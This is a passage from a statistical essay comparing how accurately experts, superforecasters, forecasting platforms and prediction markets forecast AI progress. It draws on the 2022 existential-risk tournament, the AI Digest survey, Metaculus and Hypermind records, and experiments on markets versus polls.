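The fourth p-value is the last to meet its cut-off, so the first four comparisons count as significant, including the third, which misses its own cut-off. Without any correction, five differences would have been significant, and with Bonferroni only one. The procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. Comparisons that share a forecaster may not meet these requirements exactly. Giacomini and White suggest the same procedure for finding which of several conditions is responsible when their test rejects equal accuracy.

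A correction for multiple comparisons only works if it counts every comparison anyone tried. If an analyst runs the ten-question example with three scoring rules, two deadlines and four ways of grouping the questions, she has 24 chances to find a difference, even if she reports only one comparison.

Leaderboards usually compare everyone with whoever came first. The leader of a large field has probably been lucky as well as good, so an ordinary test of the leader against the rest overstates the evidence that the leader is more accurate. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe tests, beginning with White's in 2000, of whether the best of many forecasts really beats a benchmark fixed in advance. These tests compare the winner's margin with the largest margin that luck would produce across the whole field, a margin that grows with the number of entrants.

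Large gaps remain significant after all these adjustments. In ForecastBench's human comparison, the superforecasters rank first, and each of the other nine entries in the top ten has p < 0.001 when compared with them. A Bonferroni correction for nine tests would require only p < 0.0056.

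## Experts and superforecasters on the same AI questions

ForecastBench compared superforecasters with the general public and with language models. Testing whether superforecasters forecast AI better than specialists requires asking both groups the same AI questions and waiting for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this twice, in a 2022 tournament and in a panel that began in 2025. The tournament has accuracy scores, while the panel has many more forecasts about AI but few known outcomes. Between the two, the online publication AI Digest ran a survey whose results allow a comparison of people who expect very powerful AI soon with people who expect it later.

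### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants and four stages. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives encouraged both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Each group therefore had good reason to learn from the other. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument did not materially change either group's forecasts, so convergence does not explain their equal accuracy. The specialists began more pessimistic about threats to humanity, especially long-run threats from AI, and stayed that way.

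The institute's posts give different sizes for the two groups. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and other posts reverse the two figures. The numbers are so similar that swapping them barely changes the uncertainty in a comparison of averages. The number of AI specialists matters more, because one or two unusual people can shift the result in a small group. The experts also included specialists in other fields and people who study existential risk in general. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which feeds the tournament's forecasts into a model of AI timelines, pools all the experts because few AI specialists answered some of the AI questions.

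### Equal accuracy over 38 questions

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In announcing the report, the institute described the result as "overall performance parity". The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not significant.

A standard deviation here measures how much individual participants' scores vary. If the scores are normally distributed, a typical member of the best group would rank at about the 57th percentile of the worst group, and a random member of the best group would be more accurate than a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. The institute also gave the questions to a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd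 percentile.

In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute calls the gap "not significant" but does not name the test or say whether it treated people or questions as the sample. In a rough test across people, with groups of 80 and 89, the standard error of the gap is √(1/80 + 1/89) = 0.15 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.18 has a p-value of about 0.24 and a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.48. This assumes that everyone in both groups answered every question. Using a smaller subgroup of experts would widen the interval. A test across questions requires the loss difference on each of the 38 questions and could give quite a different answer, as happened with the two panels of 50 in the earlier example.

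Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that assumes no change gives an unlikely event a probability near zero, so whenever the event doesn't happen, the algorithm scores slightly better than a careful person who said 5%. The person would score better if the event did happen, but a few years may be too short to see that.

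Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that they beat the trend forecast. The median of a panel of experts is probably a better choice than a single superforecaster, even if superforecasters are slightly more accurate individually.

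### Four AI questions

The groups look much less alike on AI. The institute published the probabilities that the groups gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which has questions about long passages of text.

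| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A benchmark score is a number, so these figures are most naturally read as the probability of progress at least as fast as what occurred. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average 50%, because the outcome would land above her midpoint half the time and below it the other half. By that standard, the experts did nothing wrong on QuALITY, where the result landed close to the middle of their range. On MATH and MMLU, the result landed in the top tenth of the superforecasters' probability distribution.

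Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more each time. Four questions are too few to show that experts forecast AI better in general, especially since all four depend on how quickly the same few language models improved. But they do show that the two groups' equal accuracy over the whole tournament is a poor guide to their accuracy on AI.

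The tournament's climate questions suggest how both results could be true. Here the superforecasters were closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the experts expected 0.60 million, and the total was 0.01 million. (All four forecasts are medians.)

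In both fields, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The experts in the two fields were different people, so a few unusually optimistic individuals can't easily explain the pattern. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it. If the same tendency affected the other resolved questions, its gains and losses in accuracy would partly cancel in the overall average, as the benchmark and computing questions did in the ten-question example. One could check for this with Giacomini and White's test, using the question's subject as the condition.

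The groups also differed less from each other than from an outside estimate of growth in training spending, one driver of AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with figures from Epoch AI, an independent research institute. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts' implied 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Epoch's figures are estimates too, so they don't show who was right. But comparing only experts and superforecasters wouldn't reveal an error that both groups made.

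### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Participants had forecast the year this would happen, but their forecasts can be scored as if the question had been "Will it happen by July 2025?" Setting the deadline at the date of the event worsens every forecaster's score, so the scores are useful only for comparing the groups.

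| Scoring rule | Experts (8.6%) | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 | 0.119 |
| Logarithmic | −ln 0.086 = 2.45 | −ln 0.023 = 3.77 | 1.32 |

The experts' loss is 12% lower than the superforecasters' by the Brier score and 35% lower by the logarithmic score. A Brier score can't exceed 1, and both groups are close to that, so there is little room for a gap between them. The logarithmic score has no ceiling. Its gap depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities:

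ln(8.6 / 2.3) = 1.32

If the forecasts had been ten times higher, at 86% and 23%, the logarithmic gap would still be 1.32, but the Brier gap would rise from 0.119 to 0.573. The difference between "very unlikely" and "almost impossible" therefore has a large effect on the logarithmic score and little effect on the Brier score. Which score is better depends on what the forecasts are for. A government might prepare for an event at 9% but not at 2%, in which case the logarithmic score comes closer to measuring what matters for its decision.

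If AI had not won gold, the superforecasters' lower probability would have earned a Brier score of 0.0005, only 0.007 better than the experts' 0.0074. If both groups gave these same two probabilities to many unlikely events, the superforecasters would need about 18 events that didn't happen for each one that did to do better overall by the Brier score, and 20 by the logarithmic score. Their probabilities would therefore be the better forecasts if fewer than about one in twenty of the events happened. Many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur, and lower probabilities scored better on those.

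The institute found correlations close to zero, none of them significant, between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. Accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't show whom to believe about the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this may be because the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, so short-run questions do little to separate them from everyone else.

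### Short and long timelines in the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 addresses this more directly. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where eight measures of AI progress, risk and public attention would stand a year later. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI.

The respondents fall somewhere between experts and interested amateurs. The AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and of those, 80% had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected faster progress than most people do.

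The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. SWE-bench Verified tests software repairs, Cybench tests computer security, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics. The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Measure | Value given in survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing outcome |
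|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

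On every benchmark, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than an assumption of no change, usually by a wide margin. Respondents' forecasts were well below the result on Cybench, a little above it on SWE-bench Verified, and almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it scored about 25% on the benchmark, where the previous record was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. Combining the two groups produced a nearly perfect forecast because their errors were in opposite directions.

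On Cybench, some respondents thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. These respondents were forecasting what laboratories would disclose as well as what their models could do. Experts may know more than superforecasters about the models, but that doesn't necessarily help them predict disclosure.

Revenue was the largest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date, as the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

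The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, though its third ruling is open to dispute. Under those rulings, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

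Averaged over the seven measures in the table, 77% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, and for the five benchmarks alone the figure is 81%. The respondents therefore appear almost perfectly calibrated, but the evidence is weaker than the number of intervals suggests. All 111 intervals for revenue were checked against a single number, and if the companies had grown more slowly, many of the intervals that missed would have been right. The sample is therefore closer to seven outcomes than to 906 intervals. Most respondents also skipped this part of the survey, and those who answered may have been more careful than the rest.

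Epoch AI split respondents by whether they expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 or only later, then averaged each person's scores on the benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. The short-timeline group averaged −0.014 and the long-timeline group +0.059, a difference that was not statistically significant (t-test, p = 0.39).

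A gap of 0.073 with p = 0.39 implies a standard error of about 0.085 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.09 to 0.24, where positive values favor the long-timeline group. That interval is narrow compared with the range of individual scores, and a person's camp explained very little of how well they did.

In both groups the mean was lower than the median, probably because a few people scored very badly. Such scores inflate the standard error of a t-test and can hide a difference between typical members. But the medians (+0.023 and +0.088) are just as close together as the means, so a test less sensitive to extreme scores probably wouldn't show a large gap.

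The sample in this test is people, so the test doesn't show how the camps would compare in another year. People with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, which would have helped their accuracy in a year with faster progress.

Equal accuracy in forecasting benchmarks doesn't show which group is right about timelines. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards machines that can do everything. The forecaster Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree in roughly this way, so their timelines could differ by decades even if they forecast the same FrontierMath score.

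### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer study has a much larger and more carefully chosen group of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The panel began in June 2025, and its experts answer a new set of questions roughly every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public.

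Most of the superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The others qualified by doing very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The superforecasters also seem to have put more work into their answers than the experts did. About 47% of their written explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. If the superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, effort will be a possible explanation alongside skill.

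Experts and superforecasters mostly agree so far. In spring 2026, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity in importance by 2040, a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Murphy and colleagues also found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, though most of the panel expects slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

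The groups have similar medians, but forecasts vary a lot within each group. When asked whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between individuals, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. It is therefore hard to predict someone's forecast just from knowing that she is an expert. Comparing group medians also leaves out most of the variation that could show who forecasts well.

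The early outcomes suggest that the experts have again underestimated AI. In a late 2025 survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented under the post that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still far too low, but the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

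Forecasts of AI's "time horizon" are more useful for comparing groups. METR, an independent organisation, gives AI models software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the record at the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

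On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast for December and came within 18 minutes of the experts' and 24 minutes of the superforecasters'. The question resolves to the longest horizon reached by the end of the year, so the answer can't be lower than Mythos's result unless METR revises its figures.

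When this question resolves, it will provide almost no evidence about which group is more accurate, because the two medians differ by only six minutes. Whatever the outcome, the groups' absolute errors can't differ by more than that. If the record ends the year at 8 hours, for example, the experts will have missed by 4.6 hours and the superforecasters by 4.5.

They disagree more about dates, and here the superforecasters expect faster progress:

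| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches an 8-hour horizon at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts on all four AI questions, and they may have learned from being wrong. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's importance in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and the experts by 0.20. The makeup of the expert group has also changed, since the panel includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament recruited people who study threats to humanity.

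The reversal is only partial, because experts still tended to expect more progress when the groups disagreed on the panel's questions from late 2025. But experts did better on AI in 2022 because they expected faster progress than the superforecasters, and on some important questions they no longer do. Their better record from the tournament is therefore a weak reason to prefer their forecasts now.

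The forecasts of when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes from the institute, may be the first to show that one group was more accurate. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI forecasting programs had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville works with a company that builds such programs, but the finding is the institute's. The question remains open because it requires AI to beat the superforecasters. If AI does so by the end of 2028, the superforecasters' median will have been closer than the experts'.

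## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms compared with experts

The 2022 tournament asked experts and superforecasters about AI but included no prediction market or forecasting platform. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared the tournament's two groups with two platforms and with his own forecasts. The best-controlled evidence on markets comes from geopolitical forecasting, where researchers randomly assigned people either to trade or to state probabilities.

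### Steinhardt's ranking

Jacob Steinhardt is a professor at Berkeley whose research group created the MATH benchmark. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts of MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks from Hypermind, a company whose forecasters earn money for accuracy. The forecasters expected the MATH record to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and it reached 50.3%. Minerva, the model that set the record, came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the record would have been about 7% and the forecast would have been slightly too high.

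In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts of the record scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in June 2023. The records turned out to be 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. Metaculus's combined forecast on the same day was similar but a little higher. Steinhardt judged it slightly better than his own, since his larger error was underestimating the MMLU result.

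Hypermind's forecasts closed a month later, so its forecasters had more information. Steinhardt thought they did better than Metaculus on MATH, where their distribution was narrower and still contained the result. On MMLU, the result was far outside their distribution. Their July median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt thought combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

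Hypermind served as a forecasting platform for these questions, although people sometimes call it a prediction market. Participants entered probability distributions instead of trading, the site combined them, and the most accurate participants earned shares of a prize pool. Steinhardt's comparison therefore contains no market price. The site also capped the width of the distributions on some questions, which made it hard for participants to allow for a large surprise.

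The tournament's questions covered 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt couldn't score its forecasts. He compared them with Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for 2024. A forecaster's 95th percentile should leave a 5% chance of a higher result. According to Metaculus, the chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. The chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile was about 15% on MATH and 30% on MMLU.

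| Steinhardt's order | Type of source | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and Steinhardt, about equal | Platform; expert | Two results |
| Tournament experts | Experts | Metaculus's later forecast |
| Tournament superforecasters | Superforecasters | Metaculus's later forecast |
| Hypermind | Platform | Two results |

Steinhardt qualifies his own success with "N=2", and the same caveat applies to the whole ranking. He ran no statistical test, and none could have found a significant difference, because with two questions a permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.5. The two platforms came first and last, which is a reason not to assume that platforms are all equally accurate.

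The ranking of the tournament groups also relies on Metaculus's forecast as the standard for comparison. Steinhardt trusted that forecast because it had an extra year of information and the site had done well the year before. The tournament's results later supported his judgment, with experts doing better than superforecasters on both benchmarks.

A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. He was thinking of informal hallway conversations, whereas experts in the tournament gave numerical forecasts and could earn small rewards for accuracy. He suggests that the extra effort improved their forecasts, and that experts who choose to register forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't. If so, a platform's advantage over experts depends partly on whether the experts made formal forecasts.

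### What Metaculus's record on AI shows

Open Philanthropy commissioned AI questions from Metaculus, and Hypermind ran them in parallel, which could have allowed a much larger comparison of platforms. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes, and Good Ventures' *Hypermind* (2021) records a further $121,124 for Hypermind to collaborate on the tournament. But Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts on the 69 resolved questions, and nobody appears to have published a paired analysis of the two sites.

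About 70% of the Metaculus forecasts beat Prieto's baseline, a uniform distribution that gives equal probability to every value in the range a question allows. The skill needed to beat it depends on who chose the range and how. For example, if a benchmark record stands at 40% and can only rise, but the question allows answers from 0% to 100%, the uniform forecast puts 40% of its probability on values that can't occur, and beating it takes very little skill.

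Accuracy did not vary detectably with how far ahead the question looked or with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. Prieto suggests that crowds of this size may already be large enough that adding people helps little. He also found that forecasts that were too optimistic tended to miss badly, with the result more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the forecast distribution than between the 10th and the 50th.

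In 2023, three Metaculus staff members, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred, studied every resolved AI question on the site in response to a claim that its yes/no forecasts on AI were close to chance. They scored two versions of the site's forecast. The Community Prediction is the site's usual recency-weighted median. The Metaculus Prediction also gives more weight to people with good records and makes the combined probability more extreme.

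| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline is 50% for a yes/no question and a uniform distribution for a numerical one. The Community Prediction's loss was 17% lower than the baseline's on yes/no questions and 44% lower on numerical ones. When the staff resampled the numerical questions, the community did as badly as the baseline in less than 0.1% of the resamples.

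The evidence on yes/no questions is weaker. The staff simulated outcomes on the assumption that the community's average probabilities were exactly right. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the community scored worse than its observed 0.207, so that score is compatible with perfect calibration. But always forecasting 50% is a weak baseline if most questions resolve the same way.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found that always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" gave a Brier score of 0.216 on about 1,500 recent Polymarket questions. If Metaculus's AI questions had an equally lopsided split between "yes" and "no", the Community Prediction's lead over the baseline would fall from 0.043 to 0.009. This comparison is slightly unfair to forecasters, because nobody knows the exact frequency until the questions have resolved.

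Both studies therefore tested whether a platform was better than an uninformed forecast. Neither tested it against experts or a market.

### Markets and polls in geopolitics

A prediction poll asks people for probabilities and combines them, as forecasting platforms do. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared polls with a prediction market in the first large experiment of this kind. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of a tournament. The researchers randomly assigned them to trade on a market, state probabilities alone, or state probabilities in a team. Traders competed on earnings and the others on Brier scores. The analysis excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

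Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons, but the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

Recalibration here mostly means pushing the average away from 50%. If several people each have a different piece of evidence for an event, each may reasonably say 70%, but someone who had all the evidence would say more. The researchers' later work uses the formula

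adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average and a is a number fitted to earlier questions. With a = 1.5, an average of 70% becomes 78%.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) added superforecasters to the comparison in *Crowd prediction systems*. They used 136 questions from the tournament's fourth season and four separate crowds: 122 superforecaster traders, 139 superforecaster poll members, 404 ordinary traders and 430 ordinary poll members. The scores below are average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, which doubles the usual score for a yes/no question.

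| System | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The researchers fitted a model that allows for the difficulty of each question and found that the choice of forecasters affected accuracy more than the choice of system. Using superforecasters lowered the loss by 0.045 (p < 0.001), while using a poll instead of a market lowered it by 0.015 (p = 0.13). Even a plain average of the superforecasters' answers had a 15% lower loss than the ordinary poll with all its statistical adjustments.

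Atanasov and colleagues call polls and markets "statistically tied". The standard error of the gap was 0.010, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.035 in favor of polls to 0.005 in favor of markets. Polls could therefore have an advantage almost as large as that of superforecasters over ordinary forecasters, while a large advantage for markets is much less compatible with the data.

The comparison of systems is also less reliable for superforecasters than for ordinary participants, because the researchers randomly assigned only the ordinary participants. Superforecasters from earlier seasons chose their own system, and 85 of 107 chose the poll. Newer superforecasters mostly stayed with the system in which they had qualified. If the most skilled or committed people preferred polls, their skill or commitment explains part of the poll's lead among superforecasters.

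The results of these experiments don't transfer directly to the sites that publish AI forecasts. The markets used play money, so they don't show how accurate markets are when traders risk their own money. The winning polls used weights fitted to earlier seasons, and the most accurate member of an ordinary team counted about 16 times as much as a typical member. Metaculus's Community Prediction weights people only by how recently they forecast, so in that respect it is closer to the simple average that was less accurate than the market in 2017.

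In the same tournament, the superforecasters' team polls were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information, according to an earlier study that Atanasov and colleagues cite. This is good evidence that subject knowledge and secret information don't guarantee an advantage. It is weaker evidence about AI forecasting, where experts did better than superforecasters on all four questions in the 2022 tournament.

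### Metaculus and Manifold on matched questions

*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compares a forecasting platform with a prediction market outside the laboratory. A program had copied questions from Metaculus to Manifold, where people trade with play money. The author, a Metaculus employee, found 64 copied yes/no questions that had resolved and scored both sites' forecasts on each question over the same period.

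Metaculus was more accurate than Manifold, with an average Brier score of 0.084 against 0.107. It did better on 48 of the 64 questions, and a paired t-test on the scores gave p = 0.00013. A second test, a bootstrap and a comparison of logarithmic scores led to the same conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in Brier scores, calculated from the p-value, runs from about 0.012 to 0.034.

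All of these tests treat the questions as independent, but many were about the war in Ukraine, so one unexpected development could have moved a dozen of them in the same direction. If the 64 questions contained only as much independent evidence as 16, the t statistic would fall from about 4.1 to 2.0 and the result would narrowly miss significance. The conclusion is fairly robust, but less so than a p-value of 0.00013 suggests.

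The sample also favored Metaculus. The person who ran the copying program chose questions that interested him from those Metaculus users had already found worth asking. Many more people forecast these questions on Metaculus than on Manifold. A commenter thought that some of the Manifold markets had fewer than ten trades and that their prices were obviously wrong. The result may be due more to how active each site was than to the difference between polls and markets.

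Publishing such a gap can also close it. The author points out that someone could write a program to trade on Manifold whenever its price differed from the Metaculus forecast. If enough people did this, the two platforms would become equally accurate, but only because Manifold traders were copying Metaculus.

### When a price is not a probability

If enough people can trade freely whenever they think a price is wrong, the price should reflect their combined knowledge. But even when traders agree on everything relevant to the price, it can still differ noticeably from their average belief.

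Li and colleagues mention a caveat from the economist Charles Manski, who in 2006 analysed markets whose traders disagree. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each. Sixty think an AI milestone is 65% likely, forty think it is 10% likely, and each spends all their money on the side that looks cheap. At 60 cents per "yes" contract and 40 cents per "no" contract, the first group can buy 10,000 "yes" contracts with its $6,000, and the second can buy 10,000 "no" contracts with its $4,000. These quantities match, so the market price is 60 cents, or 60%.

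The traders' average belief is only 43%, while a platform that took their median would publish 65%. The market price, the mean and the median therefore give three different forecasts from the same opinions. The price also depends on how much money each trader has. If each of the forty sceptics had $400 instead of $100, the price would be 27%, even though no one's opinion had changed.

Thin trading makes prices noisier. In a double auction, people trade only with one another, so a price can sit unchanged for weeks if nobody wants the other side. An alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. In the version that Atanasov and colleagues tested, the price of a "yes" contract as a share of its payout is

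price = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

where Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders have bought from the program. The number b controls how quickly prices respond. At their setting of 250, someone who buys 100 "yes" contracts in a new market moves the price from 50% to 60%. At a setting of 25, the same purchase would move it to 98%.

The researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one of the two designs and compared the prices on 147 questions. The automated design was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened. Specialised questions about AI benchmarks may well attract few traders, so the exchange's design could matter more for them than for questions about an election.

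Fees leave a range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct. If each trade costs 2 cents per contract, a trader who believes an event has a 62% chance will buy only below 60 cents and sell only above 64, so any price in between is compatible with her belief.

Forecasts with distant deadlines have a larger problem, because traders' money is tied up until the question resolves. Suppose a contract resolves in two years and savings earn 5% a year. A trader who is certain of "yes" should pay no more than 1/1.05² = 91 cents, so a price of 91% may reflect complete confidence. If she instead thinks the event has a 1% chance and "yes" trades at 5 cents, buying "no" at 95 cents gives her an expected gain of about 4% over two years, while savings would earn more than 10%. She has no reason to bet against the event until "yes" costs more than about 10 cents. An exchange can reduce this effect by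 paying interest on open positions.

Bettors also tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called favorite–longshot bias. This affects scores less than one might expect, by an amount that depends on the scoring rule. If an event with a 2% chance trades at 6%, the expected Brier score rises from 0.0196 to 0.0212 (8%) and the expected logarithmic score from 0.098 to 0.117 (19%). A low price on a dramatic AI event in the distant future could be too high for both reasons, and a reader who treats it as a probability would then overestimate the risk.

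Markets reward people for using private information, an advantage that may matter for AI. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, a participant in both Hypermind and the tournament wrote that he had known GPT-4's MMLU result many months before the public and had stayed out of the question for that reason. One reader replied that prediction markets should encourage such trades, and another objected that employees and testers have promised to keep results secret. Insider trading may let a market predict announcements better than any outside expert can, but this advantage disappears if insiders keep their promises.

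### Testing forecasters against the price

When people forecast an event that also has a market price, an analyst can test whether their forecasts improve on that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that has not been peer reviewed, applies this test to ForecastBench. The questions are general rather than specifically about AI, and the "market" includes forecasting platforms as well as exchanges.

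The test subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question, so a negative average means the forecaster was more accurate than the market. On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters' median scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The 95% interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, with p = 0.017 before any correction. The p-value appears to be one-sided, and doubling it would give 0.034.

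Dominus ran the same test on 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The smallest p-value in favor of any entry was 0.004, for an AI system called Cassi. With 527 tests, it would have to be below 0.0001 to be significant on its own.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were part of the benchmark's design from the beginning. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

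The superforecasters' result does not show that they would beat a market without seeing its price. ForecastBench gave them a price from ten days before the forecasts were due, and some of them referred to it when explaining their answers. Starting from a price makes beating it easier. If the price is m, the true probability is p, and the forecaster moves the price by d, her expected Brier score changes by

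d² − 2d(p − m)

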